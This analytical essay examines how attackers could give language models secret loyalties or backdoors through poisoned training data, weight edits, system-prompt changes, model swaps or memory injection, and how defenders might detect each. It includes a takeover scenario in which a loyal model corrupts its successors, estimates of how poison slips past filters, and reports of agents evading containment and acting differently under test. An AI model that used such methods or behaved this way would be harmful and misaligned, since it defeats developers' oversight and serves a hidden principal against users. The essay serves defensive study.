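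This conclusion rests on small numbers. A random sample of 100 from the most diluted dataset should contain about three poisoned examples, and the monitor gave one of them the top rating. It also gave the top rating to two clean examples in each sample. A person can easily check three flagged conversations, but at the same rate, a million examples would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

Sampling also works only when the poison is fairly common. If the poisoning rate were 0.1%, as in several of the pre-training experiments, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of containing any poison (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A developer would then have to check most of the data.

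A cleverer attacker might also use examples that look harmless. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, a model could not pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. That attack gave models a preference for something, such as a country, which is much weaker than a loyalty they would make plans to serve. Lamerton and Roger accept that such methods might defeat their monitor.

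### Is a loyalty much harder to plant than a trigger?

Researchers disagree about how much poisoned data it would take to give a model a broad loyalty. Some think it would take far more than a backdoor does, because the model has to learn a lasting inclination to pursue someone's interests and apply it in situations the attacker never foresaw. A backdoor only requires the model to connect a trigger with a response.

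Critics of this view reply that the model already has nearly all the information it needs. A large model has been trained on text about every major government and company, and has learned roughly what each wants. Its training text also includes a great deal by advertisers, lobbyists and others who push an interest while trying to appear neutral. Further training would only have to move the model into a role it has already learned about, and a fairly small number of examples might do that.

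Some experiments support the critics. In work on *inductive backdoors*, which Banerjee and Aarne also describe, models learned both a trigger and the behaviour it sets off, although neither appeared in the training data, by drawing on what they already knew. But playing a well-known character when prompted is different from judging, during an unrelated task, whether an action would help a principal and whether anyone would notice.

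Lamerton and Roger made the only direct comparison between a secret loyalty and a simpler backdoor. They used the same method to train a model of the same size to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. This model gave the reply every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas training the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attribute the gap to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

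That makes the loyalty look more than 60 times as hard to teach, which is probably an exaggeration. After about 1,000 examples, the fixed-phrase model also gave its reply to 21% of inputs without the phrase, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. The fixed-phrase backdoor therefore took about a quarter as many examples as the loyalty to become similarly selective.

The evidence suggests that even a narrow loyalty takes more data than a simple trigger, four to 60 times as much in this one experiment. We can infer little from it about broad loyalties. The models seem to have learned a specific behaviour rather than a general tendency to help the politician, because they showed it less reliably in conversations unlike those in the main test. More capable models might generalise better from the same examples, but nobody has published a test of this.

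MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research programme the two supervise, lists how broad a loyalty's triggers and actions can be as an open question for new projects. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that the attack might not have to change much. They think the main difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is, so poisoned data that gives today's model a simple bias might make a future one scheme.

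### When a loyal model could choose its successors

A secretly loyal chatbot could do a lot of harm, but the developer would eventually retire it. In Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), Tom Davidson argues that the danger becomes catastrophic only once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research and development. A loyal model could then help build its replacements.

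In his argument, an attacker gives a model a secret loyalty and the goal of passing it on. The company comes to rely on that model for nearly all of its AI research, and the model tampers with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty. Each generation is more capable than the last. Eventually every powerful system at the company serves the same principal, and together they seize power on the principal's behalf.

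Davidson also considers a version in which the loyalty stays dormant until a copy of the model receives a password. An insider would introduce the password after the company had started using the model, and copies that had received it would pass it to others. In a third version, the model has no secret loyalty, but a password removes its restrictions. An insider could then use the unrestricted model to help corrupt later models. He finds this version much less worrying but possibly harder to defend against.

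Each step in this chain could fail. The model has to acquire the loyalty the attacker intended, which did not quite happen when Lamerton and Roger left out the refusals. It has to hide that loyalty from people who may read its reasoning and its messages to other agents. It also needs enough ability and access to act. Finally, the loyalty has to survive any later training that the attacker doesn't control, and a frontier model may receive updates for as long as the company offers it.

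*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairly recent picture of how close AI is to meeting Davidson's condition. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. In more than 90% of the work, AI did at least large parts of the task under close human direction.

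Claude did not do any of the measured work fully autonomously. People still chose the overall direction of research and made the important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028.

Davidson's condition was therefore only partly met in late 2026. AI systems could do much of an expert's work but did not yet run the process that produces their successors. The share of work that AI leads is also an imperfect guide, because a loyal model would not need to lead everything. Access to the right part of the training data might be enough. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents already generate and filter pre-training data.

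Humans review very little of these agents' work. Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of agents' work a week, out of an estimated 50 to 100 million on the company's most-used internal platform. Other AI models check the rest and flag anything suspicious. If those models are derived from the same compromised model, they might share its loyalty.

Some earlier reassurances are also less convincing now. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that models lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for someone. By November, Pistillo and colleagues were describing models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and agents that had got around restrictions meant to contain them. A secretly loyal model would need the same abilities, though none of these cases involved a secret loyalty.

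### Why a planted loyalty may be easier to catch than an accident

A model can also end up with harmful goals that nobody chose, which researchers call misalignment. Some who study both problems think secret loyalties are easier to defend against, mainly because a loyalty always has a beneficiary and someone who planted it.

When looking for a secret loyalty, unlike an accidental goal, defenders can start by listing the likely beneficiaries. Few people or organisations have both the means to plant a loyalty in a leading model and enough to gain from it. The list might include a few dozen senior officials and AI executives, or a couple of thousand people if it covered every employee who can affect training. Testers could then put the model in situations where each one's interests are at stake and check whether it treats them differently from similar people.

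Even a short list of possible principals can require a lot of testing, because the loyalty may appear only in certain situations. Lamerton and Roger used 20 automated test conversations for each combination of principal and situation they checked. At that rate, testing 25 principals in 100 situations would take 50,000 conversations, and testing 2,000 principals in the same situations would take 4 million. They think testers would have to start with the most plausible combinations.

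A method that tests specific suspicions could help here. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model a system prompt saying that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully for now. He removed any answers that looked suspicious. He then used the base model (the version before post-training) to measure how probable the remaining answers were after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a description of an ordinary one.

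Given 30 answers from the secretly harmful model and 30 from the same model without the prompt, this method correctly identified which were which 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked directly. The base model could also distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship 88% of the time. But the intention came from a prompt, and a trained loyalty might affect the answers differently. The tester also has to guess the intention well enough to describe it.

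Investigators could also look inside the model. Kwon and colleagues point out that investigators would at least know to check whether the model gives one person or organisation a special role in its decisions. That role may be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and a narrow loyalty that works like a simple trigger might leave even less to find.

The person who plants the loyalty can also be caught. Planting one would probably be difficult enough that the attacker would want help from an AI that does research, and would have to explain the goal to it in fairly plain language. A company could monitor those messages, which are far fewer and easier to understand than everything its agents write. Once it had identified the attacker, it could remove that person's access and retrain the model with some confidence that the loyalty wouldn't return, whereas retraining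 after accidental misalignment might just produce the same problem again. Catching the attacker helps less against a government, which can send someone else.

An attacker who gave one developer's model a secret loyalty would probably not have corrupted its competitors' models, so a government could buy from several companies and have the models check one another's work. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all the models at once if they share the same training methods. Cross-checking also stops being useful if one company's model gets so far ahead that no other model can follow its work.

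Planting a loyalty themselves and studying the traces is a less convincing way for defenders to learn to recognise one, because they would have to guess the attacker's method, and a different method might leave different traces. An attacker with access to training could also corrupt the monitors. Kwon and colleagues cite a study in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

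For these reasons, secret loyalties are easier to catch, but only if companies keep good records and check models for such loyalties. Davidson recommends that developers record all training data in a form that nobody can alter, audit finished models, and make sure the model they deploy is the one they audited. He expects companies to do all three by the time the danger becomes catastrophic, partly because AI will have made the engineering easier. He is less confident if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

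### Who would need poisoned data to do this

A broad secret loyalty gets a "yes" to all four questions of the replacement test. It has to work in conversations the attacker never sees, with nobody present to activate it and nothing unusual in the input. It also has to last, and in Davidson's scenario it has to outlive the model itself. (The version with a password gets a "no" to the second question.)

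Prompt injection and jailbreaks can't create this kind of loyalty, because their effects don't carry over to the model's other copies or to its next session. The loyalty has to be part of the system that everyone uses, but an insider has more direct ways to put it there than poisoning. Davidson thinks the easiest route today is probably to swap in a model that the attacker has already made loyal. Kwon suggests in the title of a February 2026 post that it may be easiest to hijack the model's "chain of command", the order in which it prioritizes instructions from different people.

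An outsider has none of these options and would need poisoning, but is also the least likely to succeed with it. Lamerton and Roger needed tens of thousands of examples to train a narrow loyalty, and they put them directly in the fine-tuning data. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned pre-training data can create a sophisticated loyalty, because the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it. Kwon argues in another post that poisoning pre-training data probably makes a loyalty easier to install, but an attacker who also needs to influence post-training is usually no longer an outsider.

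Poisoning could become more attractive to insiders as companies improve their security. If a company checks that the weights it deploys are the ones it trained and audited, an insider can no longer swap the model unnoticed and has to corrupt it during training instead. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that frontier companies did not yet reliably prevent such swaps.

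## Other ways to give a model lasting behaviour

An attacker can also get lasting behaviour without changing the training data, by editing the model's weights, changing its system prompt, replacing the whole model or planting instructions in an assistant's memory. These routes differ in who can use them, how many people they reach and how easy they are to discover.

### Editing the weights of a finished model

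Hu and colleagues put half a million poisoned documents into pre-training to make a coding agent run an attacker's command. Someone who can edit the finished model needs far less. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted a similar backdoor with a method they call Lazarus, which changes a tiny part of the weights without retraining the model.

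On an 8-billion-parameter model for command-line work, the altered agent produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test runs that contained the trigger and in none of the ordinary runs the researchers checked. They needed only 23 example runs to do this. Hu and colleagues' best result was 50.9% on a single try, though with a smaller model.

The paper describes two larger models as equally vulnerable, but at least one version of the method did worse on one of them, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it succeeded 51.0% of the time with 23 example runs and 83.7% with about 2,400. The method may not require much expertise, since Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with the central idea by itself.

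The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide this access, so companies that build their own models are exposed too. Microsoft had not seen any real attacker use the technique.

Anyone can also download an open-weight model, add a backdoor and publish the result. The developer's own copies are unaffected, so the backdoor reaches only people who download the altered version. It can last as long as they keep using that file.

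As with other backdoors, standard evaluations may miss the change, but examining the weights works better. Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can identify suspicious edits. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, defences built by such agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models without access to the original for comparison, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

That false-alarm rate is high for anyone checking a large collection. If a public library held 10,000 models and someone had edited ten of them, the check would, at these rates, flag about nine of the ten, along with about 970 unedited models.

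Comparing a model with its original is much more reliable, because an edit like this makes large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises making this comparison before deploying a model and after every update. The comparison requires a trustworthy original, so users need to know where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Even then, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

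Banerjee and Aarne, writing before Lazarus, gave direct changes to weights a lower priority because they thought such changes were easy to detect. Their examples were setting weights to zero, which leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise, which makes the model noticeably worse. Lazarus does neither, so their reasoning no longer holds well for people who get a model from a third party. It still holds fairly well for a developer, who can compare the weights with the originals.

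### Changing the system prompt

Rewriting a system prompt requires no machine learning. The new text can affect every conversation in a product, but it stops affecting new conversations when someone restores the original prompt.

This happened in May 2025 to Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions publicly on the social network X. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up unfounded claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service.

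Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the episode lasted several hours on the Wednesday, and the replies seemed to have stopped by Thursday. CNN reports that xAI gave its explanation less than 48 hours after the replies began but did not name the employee. Outsiders therefore have to rely on xAI's account of who made the change and whether anyone had approved it.

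Users noticed the change so quickly because it worked badly. Golbeck thought whoever made it had intended the claim to come up much less often. A prompt that affected only answers about South Africa would have attracted less attention, though people sometimes notice narrow changes too. In February, users had discovered a prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, and the company reversed it.

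After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock. It said the May change had circumvented its existing review process.

### When Grok looked up its owner's opinions

In July 2025, people noticed another political slant in Grok, this time with no sign that anyone had put it there. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched online for Musk's stance on an issue before giving an opinion.

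Willison (2025) reproduced this in *Grok* on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

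When Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt, he found no instruction to behave this way, although that would have been the simplest explanation. He suspected that the behaviour was unintended. xAI later gave a similar account. It said the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought and align itself with them.

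If that is right, a model can come to favour its owner's views in many people's conversations without a poisoner or a dishonest employee, and Musk could have influenced some of Grok's answers just by posting on X.

People outside xAI could also affect Grok's behaviour. Willison (2025) recounts that Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The people who spread the meme did not need access to xAI's systems, but their influence depended on Grok searching the web.

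xAI responded to both problems within a week of Grok 4's release by changing the system prompt. One new instruction told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company did not need to retrain the model to try to correct a habit that may have come from training.

How easily outsiders can see a prompt change depends partly on what the company publishes, and xAI's published record was incomplete. xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's prompt for a series of antisemitic posts that July, but Willison could not find the line in the company's published prompt history. He thought xAI should publish new prompts automatically instead of by hand.

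Other companies disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as providing no transparency about the system prompts of their most advanced systems. Zheng and colleagues showed that users can often extract a prompt anyway, but someone has to try this while the altered prompt is in use.

A prompt also applies only to the product that uses it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can write their own prompt, so changing the one in the developer's app would not affect them.

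### Replacing the deployed model

Swapping the whole model avoids the main weaknesses of changing the prompt. The attacker does not have to rely on the model to follow an instruction, and there is no suspicious text for a user to extract.

In Forethought's research note, Davidson considers a company that audits its trained model but does not make sure it deploys that same model, a situation he calls "Plan C". An attacker with enough access could fine-tune a model to serve them and deploy it in place of the audited one, without it ever being audited. Davidson writes that this "could be much easier than executing a sophisticated data poisoning attack".

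One reason is that the attacker can keep adjusting the replacement until it behaves as intended. Someone who poisons training data has to guess how the developer will use it and may get only one attempt. In Schuster and colleagues' autocompleter experiment, for example, direct retraining was much better than poisoned data at confining the flaws to the chosen projects.

But the attacker needs a suitable replacement and a way to get it onto the company's servers. The replacement must also be about as capable as the original, or users will notice. An insider with access to the original weights could start from those, while an outsider would have to steal them or break into the company's systems. Davidson presents his note as rough work and gives no example of a real swap.

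A successful swap would affect every session on the servers that loaded the new model. It would last until the company released another model or discovered the change. The company could discover it easily by computing a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the approved version. They also recommend requiring more than one person to authorise each deployment and logging who approved it.

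The same comparison would reveal an edit like Lazarus if the attacker made it after the company recorded the hash. It is much less useful during training, when the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping detailed records of each training step, but expect storing them to be a serious problem.

These controls are also weaker against people in charge. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security rules, give business reasons for unusual access and influence internal reviews.

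Davidson describes preventing swaps as purely an information security problem. Better ways to detect poisoned data would not help, since a swap may not involve any. He would therefore give Plan C only about 5% of additional machine learning research on these threats, even though he thinks it carries the highest risk.

### Instructions in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in later ones. An attacker who gets an instruction into this memory can influence later conversations without seeing them.

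Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this to promote themselves. Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in industries that included health, finance and legal services. The companies offered buttons for summarising a web page with an assistant, and the buttons carried hidden instructions for the assistant to favour the company in future.

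All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools had made using the technique about as easy as installing a website plug-in.

The study measured only attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants went on to recommend the companies. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as an assistant persuading a business owner to put the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

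Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but it is a form of prompt injection. Unlike in most prompt injection, the instruction remains after the session ends.

For that one user, a planted memory has many of the same effects as poisoned training data. It can influence later sessions without the attacker being present, even when the user asks ordinary questions. The memory might even outlast the model, if the company keeps users' saved notes when it upgrades the weights. But to influence a million people this way, an attacker would have to get an instruction into a million separate memories.

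Memory poisoning also leaves evidence that the victim can read. Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, and Microsoft advises people to do this regularly and to be careful with links that open an assistant. But few users are likely to check without a reason, and Microsoft thinks even those who suspected a problem would not know how to find it. An organisation's security team can instead search email and chat records for suspicious links.

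### What an outsider can still do only by poisoning

The table compares these routes with poisoned pre-training data.

| Route | Who can use it | Who receives the changed behaviour | How long it lasts | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model with edited weights | Anyone who can persuade people to download it | People who use that version | As long as they keep using it | Comparison with the original weights |
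| Changing a system prompt | Someone who can edit the product's prompt | Everyone using that product | Until someone changes it back | Odd answers, or the prompt itself |
| Replacing the deployed model | Someone with access to the company's servers | Everyone those servers handle | Until the next model or a check | A hash that does not match |
| Planting a memory | Anyone who can get a user to click a link or open a document | That user | Until someone deletes it | The list of saved memories |
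| Poisoning pre-training data | Anyone who can get text into the data | Potentially everyone using the model | Until later training removes it or a clean model replaces it | The training data, or tests that happen to activate the behaviour |

Insiders have substitutes for poisoning if their jobs give them access to the prompt, the weights or the servers, and so do distributors, who can alter a model before passing it on. An outsider can publish an altered model or plant memories, but neither changes the copies that the developer runs and publishes. Poisoning is the only one of these routes that lets an outsider without access to the developer's systems change how all of those copies behave. Planting web pages for live search to find comes closest, but it works only in sessions that load those pages.

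Whether an attacker is an insider in this sense depends on access, not employment. A foreign agency that steals an engineer's password can do whatever the engineer can. A contractor who labels preference data may have no access to the weights or the prompt, so poisoning could be their only option too.

Banerjee and Aarne claim more broadly that poisoning pre-training and post-training data is the main way to sabotage or subvert a model. They give other routes a lower priority because those are easier to detect. They make an exception for model swaps, which concern them, and mention prompt swaps only in a footnote.

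Ease of detection matters only if somebody checks, and Davidson suspected that frontier companies did not yet reliably prevent swaps. An insider at such a company could get the same result more directly with a swap, while poisoning would be slow and uncertain.

The ranking also fits awkwardly with Banerjee and Aarne's own list of likely attackers, because the attackers who most need poisoning are among the least able to make it work. Banerjee and Aarne put states first, and expect them to break into networks and recruit employees. A state that succeeded could use an insider's methods. Terrorist groups would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data, which Banerjee and Aarne think defenders could detect and counter more easily.

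Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning post-training data mostly requires inside access, with one exception. If a company trains its models on users' conversations and ratings, outsiders could gradually influence the model by rewarding the answers they want. This would still be poisoning, but the attacker would need only an ordinary account.

For pre-training, they consider attacks from outside relatively easy, partly because they accept that Pliny the Liberator's text on GitHub backdoored DeepSeek's R1. As the evidence for that explanation is weak, their better argument concerns filters. They take the roughly 287,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor and imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poison. An attacker would then need to supply

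287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens.

For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, this is still only about 0.0003% of the data. More complex behaviour would probably take more poison, and the calculation assumes that the filter catches every kind of poison equally well. But the calculation shows that even a very good filter might not stop a determined outsider.

Banerjee and Aarne's ranking becomes more convincing as companies improve their other defences. Neither a hash nor a comparison with the original weights would reveal poisoned training data, because the original model would already contain the attacker's behaviour.
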